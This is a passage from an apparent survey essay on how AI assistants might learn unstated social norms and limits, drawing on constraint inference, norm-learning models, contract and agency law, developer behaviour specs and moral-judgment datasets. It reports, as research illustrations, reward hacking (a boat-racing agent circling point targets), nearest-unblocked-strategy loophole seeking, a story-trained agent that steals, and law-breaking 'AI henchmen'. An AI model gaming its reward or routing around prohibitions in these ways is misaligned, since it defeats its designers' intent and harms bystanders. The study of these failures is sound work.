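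*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses bad examples as well as good ones. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says how large the gaps between the groups are. The algorithm then looks for penalties that would reproduce those gaps. In one simulated task, the penalty was 10 points for entering an orange zone and 100 for entering a red one, and the algorithm tried to recover both numbers. This method suits norms because an assistant needs to know that theft is worse than pushing into a queue, not just that people avoid both. Its disadvantages are that someone has to sort the demonstrations and that the ordinary reward must again be known in advance.

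A penalty and a constraint can also fit the same observations equally well, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. With the rewards above, a penalty of 3.5 would explain why customers don't push in, since pushing in would then score −5.5 against −5 for queuing. The penalty and the constraint predict different behaviour only when the wait is long enough to outweigh the penalty, so an observer who has seen only quiet mornings can't tell which applies. Watching people when the stakes are higher would help, but even then several sets of constraints can usually explain the same behaviour, so most methods look for the smallest set.

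*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that a learner who infers a limit from watching people forbids both the violation and every situation from which it has become unavoidable. For example, a careful driver never runs a red light and never approaches one too fast to stop, so the learner sees neither and marks both as forbidden. How many situations this rules out depends on the car's brakes. A limit learned from heavy lorries will be too strict for a bicycle, while one learned from bicycles will be dangerously loose for a lorry, which needs more room to stop. There is therefore reason to be careful about applying a limit learned from one kind of vehicle to another.

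Other recent work extends the kinds of rule that a program can learn. *ILCL* (2025) uses logical formulas to express constraints that apply over time, such as "pay before you drink", which methods that judge each moment separately can't easily express. It tests these constraints in randomly generated surroundings that the learner hasn't seen. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adapts a method that learns constraints from several tasks, but it also assumes a known reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses behaviour with several objectives, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses learning without unsafe examples.

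### Norms that everyone is assumed to share

Most of these methods would work just as well on a single expert with private reasons for every restriction. Queueing, however, is a shared norm, because each customer waits partly on the understanding that the others will. Computer scientists had long studied such norms in multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact. As Malle and colleagues recount, one line of research used deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and prohibition, to derive what a machine may do. Critics objected that designers then have to list all the norms in advance. Another line produced the BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) framework, in which a program resolves conflicts between a norm and its own aims. In some later systems, a program used the distribution of behaviour across many agents to tell widely held norms from individual quirks.

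*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) combines explicit rules with learning from observation. It adds norms to a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own reward. Each norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has not, so a norm can depend on who arrived first.

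The norms are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition names an action and a forbidden effect, such as moving onto a square that has apples on it and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, if the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Agents pursue their own rewards within the prohibitions until something triggers an obligation, then work to fulfil it.

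An agent doesn't expect perfect obedience. It asks which norms the whole population follows at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the rate of violations it is prepared to tolerate. It updates its belief in each candidate norm ν by Bayes' rule,

P(ν | actions) ∝ P(actions | ν) × P(ν)

and computes P(actions | ν) by assuming that the others know the norm, mostly obey it and otherwise pursue their own interests. This is a simplification, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan admit, since some of the others may be newcomers too. But it spares the agent from having to work out what each of the others believes about the norms, and it lets the agent pool evidence from everyone it sees.

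When an agent decides what to do itself, it subtracts an expected cost for breaking norms. With a single norm, its reward becomes

R′ = R − P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(history)

where C(ν) is the cost the agent attaches to a violation. Suppose that cost is 8 for either short cut in the café. After seeing one customer queue, an agent that started with a 1 per cent belief is about 43 per cent sure of the norm. Taking a cup then scores −1 − 0.43 × 8, or about −4.4, which is still better than −5 for queuing. After a second customer queues, the agent is 98 per cent sure, taking a cup scores about −8.9, and the agent joins the line.

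With the same figures, the model can still infer the norm after someone jumps the queue. If the penalty for a breach is 8 points, people will still push in on about one visit in 150. Each customer who queues multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by about 74, while each one who pushes in divides them by about 40. One customer who queues therefore more than offsets one who pushes in, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method no number of queuing customers could.

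Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the model in a simulated orchard, where agents ate apples that grew more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. Three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", followed five norms. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps to infer which of 68 candidate norms they followed. Because 68 norms can be combined in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways, the newcomer judged each norm separately. It learned most of the five within the 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions of steps.

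It was much worse at telling real norms from imaginary ones. In these results, a norm counts as learned once the newcomer is at least 95 per cent sure of it.

| Share of the 300 steps completed | Share of the five real norms learned | Share of the learned norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 50 per cent | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 75 per cent | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 100 per cent | 0.83 | 0.32 |

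By the end, on these averages, the newcomer believed in roughly 13 norms, of which about four were real. The share of real norms fell with longer observation. Some of the extra norms were harmless duplicates, since a duty to clean the river at 30 per cent pollution already covers the case of 40 per cent. Others came from mistaking a regular feature of the surroundings for a rule. For example, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. No agent had ever done so, but only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Similarly, if the café's staff always restock the milk in time, a robot might decide that nobody may order after it runs out.

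It also missed a real norm, which required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. After 300 steps, its average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. A farmer had to chase a moving cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist. People know that an unpaid debt is still owed, but a program that judges only by results will tend to underestimate any norm that is hard to follow.

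In further experiments, when agents "died", the researchers replaced them with newcomers. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when agents lived for 600, partly because only agents with the relevant role showed how to fulfil them. Three agents that started with no norms came to agree on some by watching and copying one another, although many were silly rules, whose content makes no direct difference to anyone's welfare. When the original five norms were in force, the agents collected more apples in total and kept more of the fields productive.

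These agents obeyed norms because their designers built in a penalty for breaking them, and no agent punished another. An assistant can learn a rule by watching, but on this model somebody still has to decide that the assistant should care about it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions could provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to obey it. They also wrote the vocabulary from which all 68 candidate norms were built, so no agent could discover a norm outside it. They suggest that language models could propose the candidates instead, and researchers have since tested whether such models can learn a community's norms from this kind of observation.

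### Acts that no rule has mentioned

However long a robot watches people, it will encounter options it has never seen anyone take or refuse. Gaus and Nichols, in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, ask whether people in such cases assume that an action is allowed unless a rule prohibits it (natural liberty) or prohibited unless a rule permits it (residual prohibition).

Whether people assume that an act not covered by the rules is allowed or forbidden depends on how they learned the rules. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that participants who had learned prohibitions assumed that other acts were allowed, while those who had learned permissions assumed that other acts were forbidden. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with 80 adults, who read about a farm with four barns, where the rule book for mice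 contained only two rules. When the rules allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns, participants rated a visit to the green barn 1.93 on average, on a scale from 1 ("not permissible") to 6 ("permissible"). When the rules forbade visits to the red and yellow barns, the average was 5.74.

A learner who trusts the teacher to be informative can reasonably infer from the rules taught whether other acts are allowed, because a teacher would mention prohibitions if nearly everything were allowed and permissions if nearly everything were forbidden. When a book contained one rule of each kind, Nichols and Gaus's participants still tended to assume that an act not covered by the rules was allowed, but less so if the act might cause harm.

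Rules about what must be done leave more doubt about what else is allowed. Forty other adults in Stegall and colleagues' study read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. They tended to think that visiting the green barn was not forbidden, but their average rating for whether it was permissible, 4.02, was too close to the middle of the scale to be a clear yes. Children aged four to six drew the opposite conclusion from the same rules. An assistant that knows only what its job requires can't assume that people will agree on what else it may do.

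The absence of a rule is also weaker evidence of permission when the people who provide the rules have forgotten some. In a study by Malle and colleagues, 80 people saw pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant and had up to a minute to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. On average, they produced 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene. In another experiment, people were slower to recognise prohibitions than prescriptions and less consistent about which ones applied. So a list of prohibitions that people write for a robot is likely to have gaps, and a robot that treats every gap as permission will sometimes be wrong.

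Customers in a café don't choose their actions to inform a robot, so the fact that nobody has done something is informative only if people had a reason to do it. Existing methods make opposite assumptions where this evidence is missing. Scobee and Sastry's search forbids as little as it can, which amounts to natural liberty, while Lindner and colleagues allow only what lies between the demonstrations, which comes close to residual prohibition.

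The choice between presuming liberty and presuming prohibition matters most for things that people can't do themselves. An assistant could order coffee from every café in the district at the same moment, then cancel all the orders but the quickest. Customers can't do this, so the assistant could watch them for years without learning whether they would object to it. If it presumed liberty, it would go ahead, and a dozen cafés would throw coffee away. But an assistant that presumed prohibition would also refuse harmless things that customers can't do, such as comparing the prices at all those cafés in a second. The people in Nichols and Gaus's experiments were less ready to presume liberty when an act might be harmful, and an assistant could do the same if it can recognise wasted coffee as a harm.

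## The view that the limits come from law, institutions and the assistant's role

On this view, the limits on ordinary errands come from laws, employers and professions, which settle many questions that past behaviour leaves open. Suppose a human assistant thinks of ordering from a dozen cafés at once and cancelling eleven of the orders. Even if no customer has ever done this, she can find out whether it is acceptable by reading the cafés' cancellation terms, asking her manager, or imagining how she would explain herself to an owner who had just poured away a cancelled latte. An AI assistant that knows how to consult such sources can manage without a complete record of what people do or full knowledge of what its requester wants.

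### A request as an unfinished contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward that guides a program with the contract that guides a worker. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, and would give the worker no reason to do anything other than what the employer wants. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and almost nobody can write one in practice. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't mean it to apply if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

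Economists and lawyers have found many reasons for such gaps, and most of them have a counterpart in the design of rewards.

| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In a program's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of everything | The parties overlook a possible event | The designer overlooks a side effect |
| Completeness is expensive | Drafting more clauses costs too much | Engineering more cases costs too much |
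| Some things resist specification | A court could not verify them | No known method can teach them |
| Better information will arrive later | The parties expect to renegotiate | The designer expects to revise the reward |
| Someone else can decide later | A court fills the gap if there is a dispute | A third party fills the gap |
| One side gains from silence | A party hides what it knows about a risk | The designer withholds information so that the program learns more general lessons |

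Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even with careful engineering. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

The comparison also suggests that a designer may think of "get coffee" as one task when it is really two, getting the coffee and not harming anyone in the break room. Harm to bystanders is harder to measure than whether the coffee arrived. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the same imbalance in schools. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, which is much harder to score. A fixed salary may therefore produce better teaching.

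By the same reasoning, a designer who can penalise rudeness only roughly may do better to reward speed less than the requester would like. In the made-up scoring scheme used earlier, the robot pushed in when the wait reached sixteen minutes. If each minute of waiting deducts half a point instead of a whole one, queuing scores 9 and pushing in scores 6.5, so the robot waits.

### Why the worker walks around the vase

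Weaker incentives make the gaps less dangerous but don't fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a standard example from AI safety to show how people fill them. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, but when it starts work, a vase is in its path. It is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. Shah and colleagues' method infers people's wishes from the fact that a vase is still unbroken. It would not help if the vase had arrived only that morning, because nobody would yet have had to take care around it.

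Suppose the employer hires a person, pays her by the box, and doesn't mention the vase. She walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to an implied term in her contract, a provision that law or custom reads into an agreement although the parties did not write it. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job, find it harder to get the next one, or feel ashamed. Because the employer can rely on this, it makes sense to hire someone on terms that leave so much out. The worker is also protected, because nobody will read an unreasonable duty into the contract, such as finishing the job after the employer has locked her out.

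Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down a community's norms as a list of implied terms for the robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right answer changes with the setting. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients need at once, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase might be sacred, and the patients themselves might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. So the robot needs to be able to predict, as the worker already can, how the community would judge an act in the circumstances.

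It also needs a reason to care about the prediction. A robot doesn't mind losing its job, and nobody can sue it. But people also respond to penalties that they impose on themselves. Adam Smith described this as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator", and even very young children will object when someone breaks the arbitrary rules of a game they have only just learned. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for machines, in which the program counts a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful. In the simplest form,

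R′ = R − P(people would judge the act wrongful) × C

where R is the designed reward and C is the size of the loss. This has the same shape as the cost in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, although the probability there concerns whether a norm exists.

Because the robot predicts whether people would judge an act wrong, rather than whether they would punish it, it can avoid a wrong act even when it is unlikely to be caught. In the earlier scheme, taking another customer's cup scored 19 and queuing scored 9. If a thief is fined 60 but caught only one time in ten, the expected fine is 6, and taking the cup still wins by 13 to 9. A robot that sets C at 60 and is 95 per cent sure people would call the act wrong scores it at −38, whether or not anyone is looking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield sometimes describe the worker as avoiding the vase when she expects the community to sanction her. Taken literally,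 this means she would be careful only when she was likely to be found out, so their proposal for machines is better than this description of people.

They also have an answer to the defender of the requester-based view who said that a norm is just one more fact about what people want. In their account, much of what looks like preference comes from working out how the community will react. A customer may "prefer" to queue because she expects glares if she doesn't. If so, a program that records her preference has recorded an effect of the norm, and it will predict her behavior badly where the norm is different. This seems right for people who queue to avoid glares, though some would surely queue out of fairness even if nobody glared.

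The vase is an easier case than the queue, however. It presumably belongs to the employer, so an implied term that protects it protects a party to the contract. The customers in the café's queue have no contract with the requester or the robot, so any protection for them has to come from the wider community's customs or from the general law.

### Whether norms would be enough

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI act according to human goals and values, will need this ability to draw on outside norms. A stronger claim is that following norms might be enough to avoid catastrophe, even if the AI never learned what people value.

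The case for the bolder claim separates learning what to do from learning what not to do. Researchers will keep improving programs' ability to do what people ask, because that makes the programs useful. Catastrophes happen when a capable program doesn't know what not to do. Most norms are prohibitions, although a few, such as the duty to help an injured stranger, require action. Programs that followed human norms would leave people in charge. People could then use them as tools, think about their own values for as long as they liked, and build something more ambitious later if they still wanted to.

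Norms also look easier to learn than values. People don't fully know their own values, and philosophers disagree about what a value is, but nearly every child learns not to litter or take other people's things. Researchers know thousands of norms themselves, so they can check whether a program has learned them. A norm is also already a community's compromise, so a program that learns it doesn't have to decide how much weight each person's wishes deserve. That decision was a serious difficulty for an assistant that adds up everyone's preferences.

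Whether norms are necessary for safety is a separate question from whether they are sufficient. Even if they are sufficient for safety, following them doesn't guarantee that a robot is useful. For example, a robot that stayed upstairs all day would break none of the café's norms, but it wouldn't bring any coffee.

The most obvious problem is that these norms developed to restrain people, and a program may be much more capable than a person. If designers forbid a capable program's best plan, it will tend to find the most similar plan that is still allowed, which researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. A coffee robot that may not cut in line could send six other robots to hold places in every line on the street. Some norms are harmless only because human skill is limited. For example, people may say almost anything that others find interesting, which works because no person is so interesting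 that others cannot stop paying attention. A program that could write messages people could not stop reading would comply with this norm and still do enormous damage.

A defender can reply that people would soon object to the six robots, and that an assistant that kept learning would pick up the new rule. This works only if norms change as quickly as the world does. Liu, Mou and colleagues' model gives some reason to doubt that they would, because it found subtler loopholes after each new rule. But their model was constrained by a list of rules. An assistant with the skill that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe would predict how people would judge the six robots before anybody had made a rule about them. The danger would then be a mistaken prediction, because a program that searches hard enough for a profitable plan is likely to find one that it wrongly expects people to accept.

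A more technical objection is that norm-following is not obviously an optimisation problem. Designers train most AI systems to maximise some number, whereas norms exclude certain behaviour and leave the rest open, so there is no single most norm-abiding way to fetch a coffee. The constraint methods described earlier avoid this problem by giving the program an ordinary goal and forbidding some ways of reaching it. That works mathematically, but it also encourages the program to go right up to the edge of what the constraints allow, which is where unblocked strategies are found.

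Even the idea of "what not to do" is unclear. A robot that stops in a doorway is doing nothing, but it blocks the way out. Another robot might refuse to enter a burning flat because the occupant hasn't invited it in, following a norm that no sensible person would apply there. Both robots apply a rule without asking what the community would say about the case, so their mistakes are evidence against fixed lists of rules more than against norm-following in general.

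### The standards of a role

People judge conduct partly by the job of the person doing it. An ambulance crew, for example, may drive past a line of cars in which a delivery driver has to wait. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) base a proposal for AI on this idea in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object to what they call the preferentist approach, which treats human values as preferences and asks AI to satisfy them. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, so the preferences shift with time and context. They also argue that a single score is a poor way to represent some values, because people can't readily trade them off against one another.

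Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a program can learn a reward from preferences if its task is narrow and people are willing to make trade-offs within it. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant as the target instead. More broadly, they propose that each AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. They present this as a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

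Under this proposal, an assistant should queue even if the requester doesn't mind queue-jumping. The requester's indifference would remove the reason to queue if the assistant existed only to satisfy that person's preferences. But the proposal holds the assistant to standards that café customers have helped to set, and they have a claim too. We already think this way about human roles. A good taxi driver stops at red lights even though a passenger who is late for a flight may not care about them.

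The standards for a role have to come from somewhere, though. For butlers and solicitors, they come from centuries of custom, training and complaints. AI assistants are new, and their role covers tasks that used to belong to many different jobs. A competitive firm might think that a good coffee robot gets its boss served before other customers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require such standards to be negotiated, which would rule this out if the other customers really had a say. But nobody has yet negotiated a coffee robot's standards with them.

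### What the law reads into an errand

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, does have settled rules for the role of a human assistant. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the US version in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An agent may do what the instruction states or implies, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to its purpose, as the agent reasonably understands it. If the agent doesn't know what the requester meant by the words, they are read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read them. Lieber's servant may therefore spend the housekeeper's money at the butcher's, but he may not commit her to buying a year's supply of beef. The agent must also be loyal and careful, and must avoid conduct likely to damage the requester's enterprise.

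These duties mostly protect the requester, just as Lieber's eight terms did. The law protects other people through liability. An agent who wrongs a stranger is personally liable, even if the requester ordered it, and an employer is usually also liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job. An employee who takes someone's coffee therefore can't use the boss's approval as a defence. This is consistent with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that the requester's consent is not enough.

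AI assistants don't fit this scheme well. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's tool, so the program itself has no legal duties. Legal scholars have suggested two ways to bring AI closer to the position of a human agent.

Courts have spent centuries deciding what vague instructions meant and what a loyal agent should have done in unforeseen situations. John Nay (2022) argues in *Law Informs Code* that programs can learn from this record how to interpret requests, and from public law what a society requires. Standards such as "reasonable care" are especially useful because they apply to cases that rule-writers did not anticipate. Nay concedes that laws partly reflect who held power when they were made, but still regards them as the most legitimate source available for teaching a machine a society's values.

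In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors (2025) want programs to obey the law as well as learn from it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that will break the law out of loyalty to the people they serve. They argue that AI agents should refuse to act illegally, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, and that the law should place duties directly on the agents. Earlier scholars tended to assume that programmers would have to translate statutes into code one rule at a time. O'Keefe and co-authors point out that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal text, so designers can aim for agents that follow a broad body of existing law.

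A law-following robot sent for coffee would pay for it and leave other customers' cups alone, but in most cafés it could legally jump the queue. Washington State requires drivers to queue for its ferries by law, but one ferry is exempt, and a law-following car could drive to the front there. At Pierce County's ferries, a program that treated the penalty for jumping the line as a price would do so whenever its requester's time was worth more than the penalty. These cases are an objection to relying on law for every unstated limit, but not to the proposal by O'Keefe and co-authors, which is concerned with serious crimes and abuses of power.

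The law gives the queue some indirect support. A café is private property, so the manager can order the robot to the back of the line or out of the building, and a person who refused to leave would usually be trespassing. But somebody has to notice and complain first. The law also depends on custom for part of its content. When judges interpret a commercial contract, for example, they often look to the customs of the trade, which no legislature wrote. An assistant that had read every statute but knew nothing about how people behave would therefore misunderstand some of them.

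### What developers ask of their assistants

The nearest thing today's assistants have to a job description is the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) directs the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, along with the likely unstated goals of users, developers, OpenAI and third parties. The model should also assume that a user has much the same goals as "an average, reasonable human being", and so avoid trivial questions. A model that did this would not need to ask whether a user who requested coffee wanted it to be stolen.

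A model may not pursue a person's wider goals just because it understands them. In OpenAI's example, a user is having trouble with a colleague. The model may suggest what to say, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI also forbids the model to enforce laws or morality. A robot following this rule would wait its turn in line, but leave it to the customers to deal with anyone who cuts in.

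For longer tasks, the model and the user need what OpenAI calls a scope of autonomy. OpenAI introduced the idea in September 2025, and that month's entry in its *Model Release Notes* compares it to a consultant's agreement with a client. The scope settles which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or disturb, and when it must stop and ask. If a user asks for a business trip to London, for instance, the model confirms the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 limit before booking anything. The model must then stay within the scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warns against very narrow scopes, because people who have to approve every small step get into the habit of approving without thinking.

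Within the scope, the model should keep side effects to a minimum, especially irreversible ones. Asked to delete old promotional emails, it might offer to archive them instead. OpenAI tells the model to prefer methods that cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users", and puts this section at the highest level of authority, which users can't override. So a requester who doesn't care about strangers can't make the model disregard them. This may not protect the people in the queue, though. Pushing in delays four people by a minute each, and a model that considered only the amount of disruption might decide that this was acceptable.

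Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies more on judgment. It describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its model, Claude. It distinguishes a person's immediate request, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally, from the person's final goals and from the unstated standards that a response should meet. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. The constitution also models Claude's conduct on that of a conscientious professional, who keeps to what people have asked and authorised and does not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. This is close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant, except that a company wrote it and the people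 affected did not negotiate it.

OpenAI has since made social norms an explicit part of its rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the version of 29 October 2026, explains that models now need to exercise good judgment where their instructions give no guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five values include care, which covers following relevant social and professional norms, and OpenAI added a default about following social norms. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* also lists revised guidance on side effects.

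The word "default" matters because, in the 2025 version, users could override default instructions addressed to their level of authority. If the new default on norms works the same way, a requester could tell the robot to push into a queue and expect it to obey, unless some stronger rule applied. That would suit a norm about how formally to address the requester, who can reasonably waive it, but not a norm about queuing, which only the people in the queue are entitled to waive.

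Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several considerations already settle many of the added examples, so they don't show a model how to handle difficult cases. An example about a robot stealing coffee would have this fault, because the law, the café, the assistant's role and nearly every requester forbid it. A more useful example would have a requester who tells the robot to jump the queue, a barista who waves it forward, and a customer at the front who hasn't noticed.

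## The view that the limits can be learned from recorded human judgments

Supporters of this view expect a model trained on enough human judgments of behaviour to recognise the unacceptable ways of doing almost any task, even if nobody has listed them for that task. For example, a developer doesn't have to explain queues to a model trained on many complaints about queue-jumpers. People record such judgments in letters to advice columns, online arguments and stories about one another's behaviour, and researchers can pay people to judge cases that this writing leaves out.

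Judgments can also reveal limits that behaviour doesn't. Shah and colleagues' robot could have learned to avoid the far-away vase if Alice had once remarked that people shouldn't break vases. A customer can tell a robot that milk is a matter of taste but waiting in line is not, a distinction that is hard to learn by watching people.

### Stories turned into rewards

Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes an early attempt to use stories, by two of the university's computer scientists, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison. Its example is a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could wait in line and pay, but robbing the pharmacy would be faster and cheaper. In an interview with The World (2016), Riedl also worried about smaller offences, such as robots insulting people or cutting in line.

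The method has two parts. A program called Scheherazade collects stories about an errand from people online and works out which events usually happen and in what order. A second program, Quixote, turns the result into a reward. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, explain the steps:

1. The system groups sentences with similar meanings into events, such as "buy the drugs", and discards sentences that fit no group.
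2. It arranges the events in a branching tree, in which each path from the root to the end of a branch is a complete story.
3. It rewards the agent for performing the next event on a path, and gives a larger reward for events that occur in more of the stories.
4. The agent learns by trial and error how to get from one event to the next.

The tree also records the agent's progress. Otherwise, the agent could collect the same reward forever by walking in and out of the bank.

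Harrison and colleagues tested Quixote in a simulated town with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy, where the agent could steal money and drugs. They wrote the 213 stories themselves instead of asking a crowd. An event earned up to 10 points, depending on how many stories contained it, and everything else cost 1 point. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent tried to get a prescription, withdrew money, bought the drugs and went home. Viewers compared its behaviour with that of an agent rewarded only for bringing drugs home, and found the story-trained agent more humanlike in 74 of 108 comparisons and the other agent more humanlike in 20.

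The researchers then removed single events from the tree, to imitate a system that fails to match a sentence to anything the agent can do. The agent still behaved acceptably in most cases, but it stole if the missing event was withdrawing the money or buying either kind of drug. Stealing took fewer steps, and only the reward for the missing event had made up for the extra steps of buying. The agent could also steal when the system matched "buy strong drugs" to both purchasing them and picking them up, unless purchasing earned a large enough extra reward.

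So the agent had learned a highly rewarded routine for visiting a pharmacy, but no rule against theft. Whether it behaved honestly depended on the size of a reward, as with the coffee robot in the earlier scoring scheme. It would also need to be trained on new stories before it could be used in a café.

Riedl (2016) acknowledges in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that stories are an imperfect source because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. A news report of a bank robbery focuses on what made it unusual, so a program that read many such reports would never learn what nearly all bank robberies have in common. Grice's account of why a requester doesn't mention the queue also applies to storytellers. Riedl's suggestions include asking people to write about typical events and using children's books that explain what happens at the doctor's. *Learning Norms from Stories*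 (2019) used a children's source, the magazine feature *Goofus & Gallant*, which is about one badly behaved boy and one well-behaved boy.

Stories may also describe some skills in too little detail, and *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) gives driving as an example. Still, learning from stories has worked in settings beyond the first pharmacy. *Story Shaping* (2023) reports that stories changed agents' behaviour in ways people could notice, and that the agents still completed their tasks.

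### Rules of thumb, paired actions and settings

Researchers can ask people to state the rules that storytellers leave out. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 everyday situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. They paid workers to write one to five rules of thumb for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. The workers produced 292,000 rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

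Workers also labelled the rules on 12 dimensions, including whether the act is legal, how many people would agree with the judgment and how much pressure people feel to comply. These labels are useful because moral judgment and social pressure don't always go together. Forbes and colleagues found acts that people consider good or bad but leave to the individual, and morally neutral acts that people feel strong pressure to perform or avoid. An assistant that made this distinction could tell a popular preference from something people demand of one another.

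A rule of thumb doesn't include a goal, and several rules can apply at once. For example, punching a friend who stole from you involves a rule against injuring people, a rule against stealing, and the view that it is OK to want revenge. The collection has no guidance on how someone with a task should combine them.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) adds goals to the norms from Social Chemistry 101. Workers wrote seven-sentence stories based on these norms, and about 12,000 were kept. In each story, a person has a reasonable intention and two ways of fulfilling it, one that respects the norm and one that violates it.

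| Part of the story | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm | It is illegal to damage someone else's property |
| Situation | Dina and her brother Kim are playing baseball, and the ball lands in a neighbour's yard |
| Intention | Kim wants the ball back |
| Acceptable action | Kim leaves a note on the neighbour's door |
| Its consequence | The neighbour returns the ball that evening |
| Unacceptable action | Kim cuts a hole in the fence and climbs through |
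| Its consequence | The neighbour catches Kim and reports him to his parents |

Of the three main collections, this one has the format closest to a limit on how a task may be done. Both actions get the ball back, so only the norm rules out the fence, and the acceptable route is slower, like queuing for coffee. Not every entry fits so well. In another story, an interrogator wants information from a suspect, and the acceptable action is to keep asking respectfully. The suspect refuses to talk, so an interrogator who follows the norm doesn't get the information.

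Emelin and colleagues trained an older language model, RoBERTa, to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. On three deliberately difficult tests, its accuracy was 79 to 84 per cent when it saw only the action, and 90 to 93 per cent when it also saw the norm, situation and intention. Adding the consequence raised accuracy to 99 per cent, but workers had tended to give good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones, so the model could judge by the mood of the ending. That clue would mislead an assistant in the café, where someone who pushes in usually gets their coffee sooner.

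Writing an acceptable action was harder than judging one. Human judges found that 85 per cent of another model's attempts fulfilled the intention and 69 per cent respected the norm. In one failure, a man wants to tire out his dog and is supposed to keep it on a lead, but the model proposed a long walk and left out the lead.

The researchers then had models write ten actions, pick the best, predict its consequences and use the prediction to write a better action. This raised the share of actions that respected the norm to 92 per cent, while the share that fulfilled the intention stayed about the same, at 86 per cent. The model was given the norm in both versions, so these figures are little evidence of whether it would have inferred the norm on its own.

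The third main collection, *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), records the circumstances in which a norm applies. Workers were given a behaviour and a setting and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. They listed conditions, such as a person's role or age, what else the person is doing, or the time of day. NormBank contains 155,000 norms in this form. In one entry, smoking a cigar in a limousine is okay if the smoker is an adult, the other passenger is neither a young child nor bothered by smoke, and the car's rules don't forbid it.

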